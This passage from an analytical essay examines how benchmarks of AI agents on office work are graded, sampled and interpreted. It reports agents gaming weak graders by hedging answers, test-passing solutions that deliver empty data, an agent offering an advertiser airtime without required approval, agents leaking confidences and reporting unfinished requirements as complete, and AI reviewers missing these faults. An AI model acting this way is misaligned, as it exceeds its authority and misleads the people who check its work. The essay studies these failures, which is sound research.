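A strict grading rule can hide nearly complete success. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on everyday errands rather than office work, but it used a rule that is also common in office tests, under which an attempt passes only if it meets every criterion. In one task, the agent had to choose a restaurant that suited a group of friends and name the files that supported its choice. Agents chose the right restaurant in 828 of 846 attempts (98 per cent) but passed only 220 (26 per cent). In 518 attempts, the agent's only fault was not naming a required file.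 That omission would hardly matter to someone planning dinner, but an auditor might reject a report because of it.

GDPval, by contrast, compares a model's work with a person's. GPT-5.2 Pro won 60 per cent of its comparisons and tied 14 per cent. If two equally good professionals tied as often, each would win 43 per cent and so win or tie 57 per cent. Human-level work therefore scores well below 100 per cent. A model's document can also win when it still needs correcting, or lose when the client would have accepted it.

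On the Remote Labor Index, an AI's work passes if a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned product and it meets the brief as well as the professional's version. Fable 5 redesigned an engagement ring far better than earlier models had, but the prongs that hold the stone were crude, and the Center judged the design unprofessional. A jeweller could perhaps have used the design as a first draft, but the automation rate does not measure that kind of usefulness.

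People often fall short of full marks too. Barton hired 12 junior accountants to do the simplified accounting tasks on which Opus 5 scored 100 per cent. They averaged about 37 per cent, and most attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours. The comparison covers only four tasks, but it shows that ordinary employees may score well below 100 per cent. An agent that scores 40 per cent on a hard test could already be better at those tasks than some people who do them for a living.

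### Graders make mistakes

Human graders are expensive, and they often disagree. On GDPval, a comparison takes over an hour on average, and two experts agree on the result only 71 per cent of the time. OpenAI's automated grader agrees with an expert 66 per cent of the time. For the Remote Labor Index, Scale Labs reports 94.4 per cent agreement, using a majority vote of three evaluators. Those verdicts may be easier to reach because most of the AI's projects clearly fail.

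The Center for AI Safety's automated judge is an AI agent that opens both versions of a project and decides whether a client would accept the AI's version. The Center tuned it on four earlier models until it passed about 3 per cent of their projects, as human evaluators had. The judge ranked models well, but it passed two to three times too many of the newer models' projects.

The judge's error was negligible for the older models and large for the newer ones, so dividing its figures by a fixed number would not correct them. According to the Center, this is because checking a project takes much the same skill with professional software as doing it. An agent that cannot inspect a 3D model will miss a fault in one, whether it is doing the work or judging it. Scores from automated judges can therefore rise faster than the quality of the work.

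Agents can also exploit a weak grader. In July 2026 Mercor discovered that some models were giving several answers to an APEX-Agents question that had only one, which Bennett and colleagues call "scattergunning". The grader checked whether the correct answer appeared and ignored the wrong ones. A new grader gives such answers no credit, and some older models score more than 20 points lower with it than with the old one. But the new grader also rejects 8 per cent of correct items, up from 5.3 per cent.

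Gemini 3.5 Flash led APEX-Agents with 49.6 per cent before the correction. Mercor's *Opus 5 tops the APEX-Agents leaderboard* later reported a new leader with 43.5 per cent. The top score probably fell because Mercor had removed the scores of models that hedged.

### Did weak equipment hold the early scores down?

Defenders of the models can argue that early scores were low because the agents were poorly equipped. When the Remote Labor Index started, agents had one hour for projects that took people days, and their computers lacked much of the relevant software and could not run Photoshop. By July 2026 agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. A second agent reviewed each result as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. The Center found that this review improved the results.

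The reply is partly right, but improving the set-up was not enough without a better model. Brand and Burnham report that the time limit and software had already improved when Anthropic's Opus 4.5 was tested, and it still scored only about 4 per cent. The three models in the July update all had the stronger set-up, and their rates ranged from 6.3 to 15.8 per cent. Fable 5's larger budget may have raised its score, though the Center set the limits so that most projects would finish within them.

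Small changes can also raise scores on other tests. On GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues added a prompt instructing GPT-5 to check its work and look at its documents as images. The black squares that had spoiled more than half of its PDF files disappeared, and its win rate rose by five percentage points.

A newer model can score lower than its predecessor if it takes fewer steps on each task. Artificial Analysis (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra on its own version of GDPval. The model took 24 steps per task, against 45 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and scored about 45 points lower on the Elo scale, a rating system from chess. Under the usual Elo formula, graders would prefer the older model's work in about 56 per cent of direct comparisons.

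ShellBench best measures how much the harness affects scores, because Koc and colleagues ran 18 models in the same five harnesses. A typical model scored 8.3 points higher in its best harness than in its worst, while in a typical harness the best model scored 47.9 points higher than the worst. Among the five strongest models, the harness made a larger difference (9.6 points) than the model (7.9 points). The choice of harness can therefore decide which of the leading models comes first. GPT-6 Astra, for example, passed 65 per cent of attempts in one harness and 55 per cent in another.

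A difference of ten points is far too small to explain why agents score 98 per cent on one test and 16 on another. The effect can be larger when an agent lacks a basic tool. Opus 4.8, for example, more than doubled its success rate on TheAgentCompany after it got a command line. But the best agents on the tests in the table don't lack basic tools. In the browser test, replacing the mouse and screenshots with programming tools added only two or three points to the top models' scores, although it cut the cost per attempt to between a third and a half of what it had been.

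### Why no score gives the share of work that AI can automate

Gemini 4 Argon's success rate is 7, 40 or 82 per cent, depending on the test, so a success rate cannot be read as the share of work that an agent can take over. Scores vary almost as much between tests within law and within finance, so limiting the prediction to one field does not make it reliable.

Averaging the tests would not show what share of work agents can do either, because the average would depend on how many hard and easy tests researchers happened to publish. One more benchmark like GDPx would lower it without any change in what agents can do. To estimate that share, researchers would need tasks in proportion to working time, the pass mark that employers use, and the tools and budget that a firm would give the agent. The Remote Labor Index comes closest to using employers' pass mark, but it excludes projects that are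 hard to display to evaluators, such as work on the server side of websites.

The upward trend in scores is much more reliable than the level of any one score. The best result rose on all five tests in the table that have results from more than one date. Changes to the tests also contributed to some of these increases, as APEX-Agents and Agents' Last Exam changed their tasks and the Remote Labor Index improved its equipment. GDPx offers a cleaner comparison because its tasks stayed the same, and its best score rose from 12.0 to 19.3 per cent in less than a month. On Barton's accounting tasks, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored close to zero, GPT-5 about 69 per cent and the leading models of late 2026 at or near 100.

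The pace of improvement is harder to judge. The best automation rate on the Remote Labor Index grew more than sixfold in nine months, but that was a gain of only 13 percentage points. The best win-or-tie rate on GDPval grew by about half in five months, a gain of 26 points. The same improvement in a model can raise its score a lot on one test and barely at all on another, depending on how hard the tasks are. Scores on a test of easy tasks rise early and then level off near 100 per cent, as they have on the browser test. Scores on a test of hard tasks stay near zero until models can do the easiest ones, and then climb.

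## Which jobs do the test tasks represent?

A benchmark samples work much as an opinion poll samples voters. If pollsters interview too many students, their average will be wrong for the whole electorate, however carefully they record the answers. A benchmark with too many programming tasks has the same problem when used to forecast white-collar work in general.

### What 43 benchmarks cover

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compares 72,342 tasks from 43 agent benchmarks with the work that people do in the US. The sample includes TheAgentCompany, GDPval and nine projects from the Remote Labor Index.

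The team used O*NET to classify work in two ways. One divides work by field into 23 job families, such as management or legal work, and then into occupations and tasks. The other divides it into 41 activities, such as getting information. The team used OpenAI's GPT-5 to assign each test task to every category that matched its instructions, so a task about a department's budget could count as both finance and management. To save money, the team mapped only 10,288 of the test tasks. It stopped drawing from a large benchmark once further tasks added almost no new categories.

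Two people checked the mapping of 90 tasks. They agreed with the model 90.9 per cent of the time on fields and 89.3 per cent on activities. This suggests the mapping is reliable for the common categories, but a random sample of 90 tasks would probably include no legal ones.

Coverage is the share of categories that include at least one task. Together, the benchmarks cover 13 of the 23 job families (56.5 per cent) and 35 of the 41 activities (85.4 per cent). GDPval covers 11 families, and TheAgentCompany, whose designers picked tasks to suit a software firm, covers seven. Because one task is enough to cover a whole family, high coverage does not mean that the tasks are distributed in the right proportions.

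The tasks are badly skewed towards computing and mathematics, which accounts for most of them but, by the team's calculation, only 7.6 per cent of US employment. Management work is 88 per cent digital but makes up only 1.4 per cent of the benchmark examples, and legal work is 70 per cent digital but makes up 0.3 per cent. The most common activities are getting information and working with computers, while hardly any tasks involve dealing with other people.

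The digital shares need some caution because a language model labelled every O*NET task as either digital or physical, even a manager's talk with an unhappy employee. Some of the 88 per cent may be work that an agent with a computer could not do.

The 43 benchmarks also include tests of online shopping, scientific research and household chores, so the figures describe agent research as a whole better than they describe office tests. The collection leaves out APEX-Agents and several other recent tests of law and finance, and the share of legal tasks has probably risen since the collection was compiled.

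### Why designers choose tasks that are easy to check

Wang and colleagues attribute the skew to "methodological convenience". Designers favour tasks whose instructions are easy to write and whose results are easy to verify. A program can check in seconds whether a software fix passes its tests, but judging whether a manager settled a dispute well might require interviews with the staff months later, and the reviewers could still disagree. A team that has to grade dozens of models on hundreds of tasks will usually prefer tasks like the software fix.

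Graders may also check only the easy part of a task. In *Design and Report Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, Hua, Na and colleagues (2026) examined 25 tasks from APEX-SWE, Mercor's software benchmark. In 13 of them, an agent could deliver wrong data and still pass every public test. One task was to archive records from a customer-support system. A script passed all 14 tests without ever opening the system. It uploaded an empty table and reported zero archived tickets. The researchers ran wrong solutions like this one for two tasks and judged the rest from the test code.

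Tests built from easily checked tasks may overstate how well agents do other work. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward. A program that can grade a test can also generate those rewards, so agents may improve fastest on the kind of work that tests contain.

Suppose a department spends 40 per cent of its working time on easily checked tasks. An agent can do 70 per cent of that work and 30 per cent of the rest, or 46 per cent overall, but it would score 70 per cent on a test made up only of easily checked tasks. A year later, the agent can do 90 per cent of the easily checked work and 35 per cent of the rest. Its test score has risen by 20 percentage points, but the share of all the work it can do has risen by only 11, to 57 per cent. A forecast based on the test would overstate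 both how much of the department's work the agent can do and how fast that share is growing. Adding more tasks of the same kind to the test would not correct the error.

The bias may be smaller than this. Wang and colleagues point out that better programming can speed up work in the many other fields where people use software. Some test designers also discard tasks that current models can do, which pushes scores down. We therefore can't tell from a score alone whether it is too high or too low for the work it is meant to represent.

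### How weighting changes the average

Even if every result is accurate, the average depends on how much each kind of work counts. In this invented test of 100 tasks, programming is as overrepresented as it is in many real benchmarks:

| Kind of work | Test tasks | Share of workers | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 70 | 10% | 60% |
| Clerical work | 20 | 60% | 30% |
| Management | 10 | 30% | 20% |

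The agent completes 42 programming tasks, six clerical tasks and two management tasks, so its success rate is 50 per cent. If we weight each kind of work by employment instead, we get:

0.10 × 60 + 0.60 × 30 + 0.30 × 20 = 30 per cent

The agent and its results are the same in both cases. If we swapped the success rates for programming and clerical work, weighting by employment would instead raise the average from 35 to 45 per cent.

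Weighting also makes small categories matter more. One more success in management would raise the plain average by one point and the weighted average by three. No weighting can make up for work that the test leaves out. If all ten management tasks are about writing reports, a larger weight for management only makes report-writing count more.

### Attempts at a better sample

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, tried to cover most of the US economy. The team, from MIT FutureTech, started with 18,786 O*NET tasks and proceeded as follows:

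1. GPT-4 picked out the tasks on which it expected a language model to save at least 10 per cent of the time. This left 11,768 tasks.
2. GPT-5 wrote realistic examples of each task, about 150 words long and with all the necessary information.
3. Language models answered them in up to 700 words.
4. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation confirmed that an example was realistic and representative, then rated five answers without being told that AI had written them.

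The results so far cover 6,648 tasks, 41 models and 60,845 ratings. The workers judged that a manager would accept 60 per cent of the answers without edits, and that 27 per cent of the answers were better than an average worker's. The acceptance rate varied by job family, from 49.8 per cent in legal work to 69.0 per cent in installation, maintenance and repair. Reweighting the job families therefore could not move the average outside that range.

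The high figure for repair work shows how much the choice of tasks matters, because it covers only tasks that a model can answer in writing and excludes physical repairs. GPT-4's screening also favoured tasks that suit AI. If models failed every task that GPT-4 removed, and the rated tasks are typical of those it kept, the success rate across all O*NET tasks would be about 38 per cent instead of 60.

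Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that their format leaves out work with files, software and repeated conversations. Half of the ratings concern tasks estimated to take a person 2.75 hours or more, which seems long for an answer of at most 700 words. Some respondents may have estimated the time for the whole task behind the example.

The study is a better guide to how much models have improved than to how well they perform now, since its newest models date from August 2025. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from 60 per cent in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70 per cent in the third quarter of 2025. Because people rated these answers, the rise shows that models also improve at work that a program cannot easily check, though not necessarily as quickly as at programming.

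The study found a "rising tide", in which success improves on short and long tasks together. In the "crashing waves" of the title, a model would suddenly go from failing nearly all tasks of a certain length to completing nearly all of them. A task that takes ten times as long has a success rate only about 6.6 points lower, which fits the weak effect of task length in the Remote Labor Index. If progress continues at the same pace, the best models would produce acceptable answers on 88 to 97 per cent of these tasks by 2030, an estimate the researchers call an upper bound.

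*JobBench* bases its tasks on a survey in which more than 1,500 workers rated how much they wanted AI to take over each of their duties. Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) chose 35 occupations in which workers strongly wanted automation and total pay was high, and built 130 tasks. Reporters, for example, wanted help checking facts against reference materials. In the resulting task, the agent has to compare water-quality data from several years with official guidance, work out which communities are at risk and assemble the material for a story. The best agent, running on Anthropic's Opus 4.7, scored 45.9 per cent on the harder half of the tasks.

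This sample may be useful for predicting where workers will welcome agents, but managers who want to cut costs may choose other tasks. Li and colleagues also kept only duties they could evaluate, and dropped any task on which the agents' attempts, taken together, met 90 per cent or less of the grading requirements. Dropping these tasks helped remove faulty ones, but it may also have removed duties that workers want to delegate and agents cannot yet do. The team strongly advises against using the benchmark to decide whether AI can replace workers.

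*ORQA* (Krishnan, Chang and Nagaraj, 2026) sampled more widely by testing knowledge instead of finished work. The researchers wrote 480 questions on 116 occupations, using material from regulators, professional bodies and similar sources, and divided them among all 21 major occupational groups according to each group's total pay. The best model answered 62.4 per cent correctly. Weighting the results by pay changed the scores only modestly, as we would expect when the questions were already divided by pay.

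But a knowledge test leaves out most of what people do at work. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who make this objection to professional exams because lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions. ORQA also has only about four questions per occupation, so we can learn little about actuarial work from GPT-5.4's score of zero for actuaries.

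The fields that suit AI best differ across these samples. In the ratings that Mertens and colleagues collected, office and administrative support scored 63.9 per cent and computing 55.6. Opus 4.7 had a similar gap on JobBench, 47.8 against 39.2. But on TheAgentCompany, the best agent in the original paper completed 38 per cent of the software tasks and 13 per cent of the administrative ones. On ORQA, the leading models scored 36 to 43 per cent on office and administrative support, well below their overall averages.

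The tests also differ in their models and grading rules, so the choice of tasks is not the only possible reason for the disagreement. But a forecast of which occupations AI will affect first would depend on which test it used. The tests agree much more about which models are best. Model rankings on ORQA and GDPval have a correlation of 0.90.

### Work samples in hiring

Employers face a similar sampling problem when choosing between applicants. Many use a work-sample test, in which candidates do a small part of the job, such as a spreadsheet exercise for payroll clerks.

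Hua and colleagues write that a test score can support a conclusion about work if the tasks are a representative sample of that work or if the score has a record of predicting performance. They suggest stating which activity a task represents, and derive 18 activities from O*NET, including analysis, coordination and record-keeping. In one GDPval task, the AI must create a tool for assessing the risk posed by grant applicants. By their analysis, this task mainly represents inspection and design, and a good result is not evidence that the AI can manage grants.

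Work sample tests predict people's job performance moderately well. A widely cited summary from 1998 put the correlation between test scores and performance at 0.54, the highest of any method it compared. Roth, Bobko and McFarland (2005) reviewed the research again in *A meta-analysis of work sample test validity* and concluded that the correlation was lower than people had thought. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) put it at 0.33 in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, compared with 0.42 for structured interviews.

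A correlation of 0.33 is useful but still allows many wrong predictions. If test scores and job performance both follow a normal distribution, the applicant with the higher test score will be the better employee in about 61 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss.

Sackett and colleagues also found that tests tied to a particular job tend to predict better than general tests of ability or personality, which is a point in favour of benchmarks built from real work. But a hiring test only has to rank applicants, and employers don't take a score of 60 per cent to mean that an applicant can do 60 per cent of the job.

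Employers also assume that people have many basic abilities, without testing for them. A clerk who can correct time sheets can almost certainly close a pop-up window, recognise a colleague's name and remember yesterday's instructions. It isn't safe to assume this of an agent. On TheAgentCompany, agents that could write software got stuck on a pop-up.

Even for people, performance on one task in an educational assessment predicts performance on another only weakly, according to *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, a 2026 paper on work-sample tests. But employers know from long experience what people with a given background can usually do. They have less such experience with AI, and even familiar categories of skill may not apply to it. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues that although models can solve mathematical problems, we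 lack the evidence to treat mathematical reasoning as a separate capability in them.

Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Zhu cites a study of 591 language models in which scores on twelve tests had an average correlation of 0.73. This helps with choosing a model, but it does not show that a model capable of one task can do another. Suppose three models complete 40, 60 and 80 per cent of spreadsheet tasks, and 4, 6 and 8 per cent of negotiations. The correlation is perfect, yet even the best model fails at 92 per cent of the negotiations. A firm that wants an agent to negotiate would have to test it on negotiations.

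## What does a real workplace add that a test task leaves out?

Many parts of office work, including negotiation, depend on other people. A payroll clerk may know how to correct a time sheet but still have to wait for a supervisor to confirm the hours. Most test tasks give the agent everything it needs at the start, including permission to act.

*Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes technical from organizational difficulty. Technical difficulty is how hard a task is for someone who has a clear goal, the necessary inputs and the authority to act. Organizational difficulty comes from other people's information, authority, interests and timing.

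Their main example is an HR employee who has to determine service dates after a merger, the dates from which the firm counts each person's years of employment. The calculation may be trivial, but the right answer may depend on a handbook, the merger agreement, an outside consultant, a benefits administrator and former employees. These sources may contradict one another, and some of the information may be confidential. With a deadline approaching, it also matters whom the employee asks first. If a benchmark supplied the right documents and asked just for the dates, a high score would show only that the agent can do the calculation.

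A task can be technically hard but organizationally simple, such as solving a complex engineering problem from a complete specification. Giving a patient a routine dose of medicine is technically simple but organizationally harder, because the nurse has to wait until a physician has ordered it and a pharmacist has checked it. The number of people involved matters less than how much they depend on each other's work. For example, twenty clerks who each process their own department's time sheets hardly need to coordinate.

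### Six sources of organizational difficulty

Barres and colleagues, of Mercor and Copenhagen Business School, drew six dimensions of organizational work from organization theory, then looked for them in 522 prominent AI benchmarks. The payroll examples in this table are invented.

| Dimension | What it covers | Payroll example | Benchmarks that claim it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task interdependence | How the task depends on other work | Wages can't go out until supervisors submit the hours | 19 |
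| Information structure | Who has the relevant knowledge, and whether sources agree | A time sheet and an email give different hours | 66 |
| Authority structure | Who may decide, approve or overrule | Only the HR manager may approve back pay | 27 |
| Temporal structure | When and in what order things must happen | Corrections must reach the bank by Thursday noon | 34 |
| Incentive structure | Whether people want the same things | A department head wants overtime to appear in next month's budget | 44 |
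| Environmental dynamism | Whether conditions change during the work | An employee resigns halfway through the pay run | 45 |

Only 118 of the 522 benchmarks (23 per cent) have papers that describe any of the six dimensions as part of the tasks, the environment or the grading, and about half of those papers describe just one this way. In all, 312 papers at least mention one of the dimensions, so designers seem to know about these conditions but rarely build them into their tests.

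GDPval and the Remote Labor Index don't claim to include any of the six workplace features, because the agent works alone with materials it receives at the start. TheAgentCompany claims to include task interdependence, information structure and incentive structure, but its paper mentions the other three features only in passing.

The 23 per cent figure probably understates how often office tests include these conditions. The 522 benchmarks also cover subjects such as mathematics, where nobody would expect the tasks to involve colleagues. In a separate set of 523 benchmarks about organizations or games, 77 per cent are described as having at least one dimension. A language model also classified the benchmarks from their papers alone, so it could have missed task features that the papers don't describe.

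Even so, benchmarks presented as covering a dimension often include only its simplest form. Of the 66 presented as covering information structure, only four include colleagues who hold knowledge the task requires, and only two involve tacit knowledge, which people use but can't easily put into words. The benchmarks usually represent authority as a written policy or a request for confirmation, whereas in a real firm the formal decision-maker may rely on someone else who knows more.

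### A workday among simulated colleagues

*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, November 2026) directly measures organizational difficulty with 100 tasks that are technically easy but hard because of the people involved. Each task is one workday in a simulated organization, and together they cover 60 occupations, including customer service, auditing and logistics.

The agent starts the day with a name, a position, an email address and a folder of background material, such as the firm's handbook, but no task list. Work reaches it through email, chat and the calendar. Across the 100 tasks, language models play 482 colleagues, who have their own roles, authority and goals and may pressure the agent, withhold information or refuse a request. A colleague acts only when the agent does something that reaches them or when the task's script calls for it, which keeps the days comparable.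 Each of the agent's turns takes 30 seconds of simulated time, so a model doesn't miss deadlines merely because it runs slowly.

The benchmark has 566 checks, each for one thing the agent must do or, in just over a quarter of them, must not do. A language model grades the checks, and the agent passes the day only if it passes all of them.

The team ran eleven models three times on each task, most of them at both a lower and a higher setting for how much the model reasons. It later added six models from earlier in 2026. This table shows five of the 17 models at their highest setting:

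| Model | Solved on a single run | Solved at least once in three | Solved every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 68.2% | 84.0% | 50.0% |
| Fable 5.2 | 57.3% | 81.0% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 55.3% | 69.0% | 40.0% |
| Opus 5.5 | 47.0% | 71.0% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.3% | 32.0% | 10.0% |

A firm can't repeat a workday three times and keep the best result, so the best-of-three success rate of 84.0 per cent has little practical value. On 34 per cent of the tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in some runs and failed in others. It failed only about 8 per cent of the checks, but a task has between five and six checks on average, and failing one means failing the whole task.

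The failures were mostly organizational. On average, agents passed 92.8 per cent of the technical checks, which they could pass on their own with what they already had, but 69.7 per cent of the organizational checks. The pass rate was lowest, at 61.3 per cent, on organizational checks that call for discretion and fairness, such as keeping a confidence or raising a colleague's mistake in private. On tasks with both kinds of check, the three strongest agents passed every technical check in 79 per cent of the runs they failed.

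In one task, the agent is the programming director of a television station, and a network broadcast displaces an advertiser's show. GPT-6.2 Astra updated the listings and informed the other departments. In two of its three runs, it also offered the advertiser a replacement slot before the sales manager had agreed in writing. The advertiser's contract, which was in the agent's files, stated that this approval was needed. One of the failed runs passed all 11 of the other checks, and the advertiser replied as though the slot were available. The agent tried to withdraw one of its two offers, but the advertiser already had the email.

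Other agents signed off hours before the end of their shift, while colleagues were still sending them work. The most common failure on discretion and fairness was to refuse to share a secret but reveal it through hedging or advice.

A second AI system reviewing the work might not catch such mistakes. The team gave five models the records of 446 workdays, but not the list of checks, and asked them to decide whether the agent had handled each day well. Four of them each objected to fewer than 40 per cent of the days the agent had failed. GPT-6.2 Astra caught 69 per cent, but it also objected to 30 per cent of the days the agent had passed. All five approved both days with the unapproved airtime offer every time they read them, and Fable 5.2 explained that the slot was the director's "to schedule".

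### How did people do in the same job?

The team also had 54 professionals take the agent's place for a total of 254 workdays. It could compare people and agents on the same checks for 186 of these days, covering 27 tasks. The professional had an AI assistant on 126 of those 186 days.

| Checks | Professionals | Average agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 69% | 95% | 98% |
| Organizational, except discretion and fairness | 53% | 74% | 95% |
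| Discretion and fairness | 56% | 57% | 80% |

The average agent clearly outperformed the professionals on everything except discretion and fairness, where its one-point lead could easily be due to chance. That comparison used 20 checks, and the 95 per cent interval runs from 11 points behind the professionals to 15 points ahead. The best agent scored higher than the professionals in all three groups.

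Professionals who worked without an assistant passed 39.6 per cent of the checks and got through 6.2 per cent of their workdays without a failed check. But the company was new to them, and they had one real hour to complete each simulated eight-hour day. An agent's turn, by contrast, took the same simulated time however much the agent read. When professionals explained 286 of the checks they had missed, they thought they would have met, or probably would have met, 204 of them in their own jobs.

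These results weaken the argument that agents can't do office jobs because organizational work is hard for AI, since people who didn't know the firm also found it hard. An employee with ten years at the television station would presumably know, without checking a contract, that the sales manager has to approve a replacement slot. The study doesn't compare agents with such employees. A firm considering replacing experienced staff therefore needs a different comparison from one considering an agent instead of a temporary worker.

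### Longer days, unassigned work and company history

In *ORGWorld*, Wong (2026) reports a similar test by another team, from December 2026. It has 56 simulated companies, each with nine business systems, a handbook and 15 simulated colleagues. During a nine-hour workday, the agent has to handle routine duties and move a project along between departments while new events keep arriving. Only colleagues can complete some parts of the project. The agent solves a workday only if it meets every responsibility and does nothing prohibited.

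Fable 5.2 solved 39 of the 56 workdays (69.6 per cent) and Gemini 4 Carbon solved 55.4 per cent, while 13 of the 18 models solved fewer than 20 per cent. The models therefore differ much more here than on tests where most leading models do well. Fable 5.2's lead over Gemini is uncertain because, with only 56 workdays, its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 57 to 80 per cent by Wilson's method.

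Both tests include work that nobody has explicitly assigned. *AutoBuddy*, a Microsoft study (Chen, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues, 2026), measured separately whether an agent finds such work and whether it completes it. The agent searches an employee's emails, chats, calendar and files for outstanding requests, ignoring those the employee has already answered or that belong to a colleague. It then tries to complete the tasks it finds.

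Chen and colleagues tested 17 models on 120 tasks. Overall scores, which include some partial credit, ranged from 0.23 to 0.70 out of 1. Weak models often failed to find the work, and Claude Haiku 4.5 missed 60 of the 120 tasks. Models in the middle found most of the tasks but often stopped before carrying them out. The strongest models mainly made mistakes while doing the work, especially in business software. A benchmark that states the task in its prompt doesn't test whether a model can find the work, so it may make weak models look more useful than they would be as unsupervised assistants.

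A real workplace also has a history and limits on who can see which records. When a payroll clerk has to explain a correction from last March, the answer may depend on the rule that applied then and on which records the clerk is allowed to open. *WorkWorlds* (Hua and Lian, 2026) starts with a company that exists before anyone writes the tasks, with dated versions and a separate view for each role. TheAgentCompany's simulated firm has no record of past operations, and on APEX-Agents the agent sees the same project files whatever its role or the date.

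### Is the gap a product of the test?

The gap on *CoworkerBench* between technical checks (92.8 per cent) and organizational checks (69.7 per cent) shows that agents can fail at everyday work even when they have the technical skill for it. It does not show that organizational work is generally harder for agents than technical work, because the gap is partly a result of the benchmark's design. The researchers chose technically easy work and made the organizational side hard. A benchmark with difficult tax calculations and helpful colleagues could produce the opposite gap.

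People who faced the same checks also did worse on the organizational ones than on the technical ones. The average agent led them by 26 percentage points on technical checks and by 21, only slightly less, on organizational checks other than discretion and fairness. Its lead disappeared only on discretion and fairness. The evidence that agents are weak at discretion specifically is therefore better than the evidence that they are weak at organizational work in general.

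The choice of tasks also lowered the scores. AI agents generated 3,354 candidate tasks, an automatic filter selected 510, partly for their difficulty, and the researchers kept 100. At least one of four models had failed each of these 100 tasks at least once, and all four had failed 46 of them. Because the test was built from tasks that models fail, the best agent could get much more than 68.2 per cent of ordinary workdays right.

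The simulated colleagues are a weaker point of these tests because they are language models too. *CoworkerBench* acknowledges that they may be more cooperative or patient than people. It tried other models in the colleagues' roles on only 30 tasks, so it could have missed a change of several points in agents' scores. Replacing one language model with another also doesn't show how an agent would cope with a person who forgets to reply or resents the question. Real work is a better check. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees.

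Mercor has a commercial interest in the result because it sells evaluations and training data to AI developers, and a newly discovered weakness gives them a reason to buy more. Some evidence counts against a deliberate bias towards low scores. The team released the code and tasks, and its automated judge was too lenient if anything. Two human reviewers agreed on 73 of the workdays that the judge had passed, and they failed eight of those. Quality-control staff rated the checks fair in 501 of 562 ratings, which suggests that a minority were debatable before the final revisions. Microsoft, which sells AI assistants for office work, has more reason to report high scores, but its best model still lost about 30 per cent of the available credit.

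A more direct test of the argument would keep the task the same and make only the organization easier to deal with. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) reports such an experiment with programming assignments. The agent receives a short briefing and has to get the remaining requirements from 26 simulated colleagues and workplace records. The two leading models passed about 63 per cent of the tests for the new features but completed fewer than 8 per cent of the 101 assignments.

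Two models, GPT-6 Astra and Seed Evolving, passed about 16 percentage points more of the tests when they received the complete requirements at the start, so missing information had caused some of the errors. But they did not complete more assignments, although so few were completed that a small improvement might not have shown up. Agents also left out requirements they already had, and 31 per cent of the requirements they reported as complete failed their tests. These results suggest that the organization is not to blame for every failure in a simulated workplace.

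### Will better models close the gap?

Scores on these tasks have risen quickly. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, solved 20.3 per cent of the *CoworkerBench* workdays on a single run, and GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, solved 68.2 per cent. The way the researchers chose the tasks could exaggerate some of the progress. They selected tasks partly by the failures of four models, including Fable 5.1, which scored 26.3 per cent against 57.3 for Fable 5.2. GPT-5.5 was not one of the four, so the comparison between the two OpenAI models is fairer. The best score more than tripled in seven months, which is a reason to doubt that organizational difficulty will hold agents back for many years.

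The improvement was uneven, however. The three strongest agents left work undone less than a fifth as often as the three weakest, but they overstepped their authority a little under half as often and revealed private information about 60 per cent as often. More reasoning had a similarly uneven effect, leading to 30 per cent fewer failures to do something required but only 10 per cent fewer failures to hold back.

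The team also compared its results with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of benchmarks into one number for each model. Across nine models, the success rate on a single run correlated at 0.93 with the index. A high score on these workdays therefore mostly reflects a generally strong model, as Zhu found for other office tests.

Keeping confidences may be an exception. Across 15 models, the pass rate on the 36 checks of this skill correlated only 0.30 with the index, compared with 0.87 for all other checks. If this result holds up, the model with the best general scores will usually finish more work, but a firm won't necessarily be able to trust it with personnel files.

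The evidence is still thin. The team singled out this skill after looking at the results, although the finding holds up in a statistical test that accounts for this choice. Human reviewers and the judge also agreed less often on these checks than on others. When the researchers left out the four models used to select the tasks and two of their successors, the difference between the two correlations shrank and was no longer significant. Stronger models also keep more secrets, with the three strongest failing 31.4 per cent of these checks and the three weakest 48.2 per cent.

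Firms can also make the organization easier for an agent to work in by writing down who approves what or giving the agent the authority it lacks. Barres and colleagues doubt that this difficulty will disappear, even in a company staffed by agents, because someone must still know who holds which information and who may decide. They add that faster work could make coordination harder, since each change would affect other people's work sooner. The television station could prevent the airtime mistake by holding every email to an advertiser until the sales manager approves it, but the sales manager would then have to read them all.

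## How reliable must an agent be before a firm hands over the work?

If a sales manager at a television station has to read every email an agent writes, the station pays for the manager's time as well as for the agent. A success rate measures how often the agent fails, but whether the agent is worth having also depends on the cost of catching its failures and the cost of the ones nobody catches.

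### Solving a task once and solving it every time

Researchers who run an agent several times on each task usually report three figures:

- **pass@1** is the average success rate on a single run.
- **pass@k** is the share of tasks the agent solves at least once in *k* runs.
- **pass^k** is the share it solves in all *k* runs.

On the simulated workdays of *CoworkerBench*, GPT-6.2 Astra has a pass@1 of 68.2 per cent. Suppose all the workdays were equally hard and each run were independent of the others. The agent would then fail three times in a row with a probability of 0.318³, or 3 per cent, and succeed three times in a row with a probability of 0.682³, or 32 per cent. The actual results are different:

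| | Independent, equally hard tasks | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Solved at least once in three runs | 97% | 84.0% |
| Solved every time | 32% | 50.0% |

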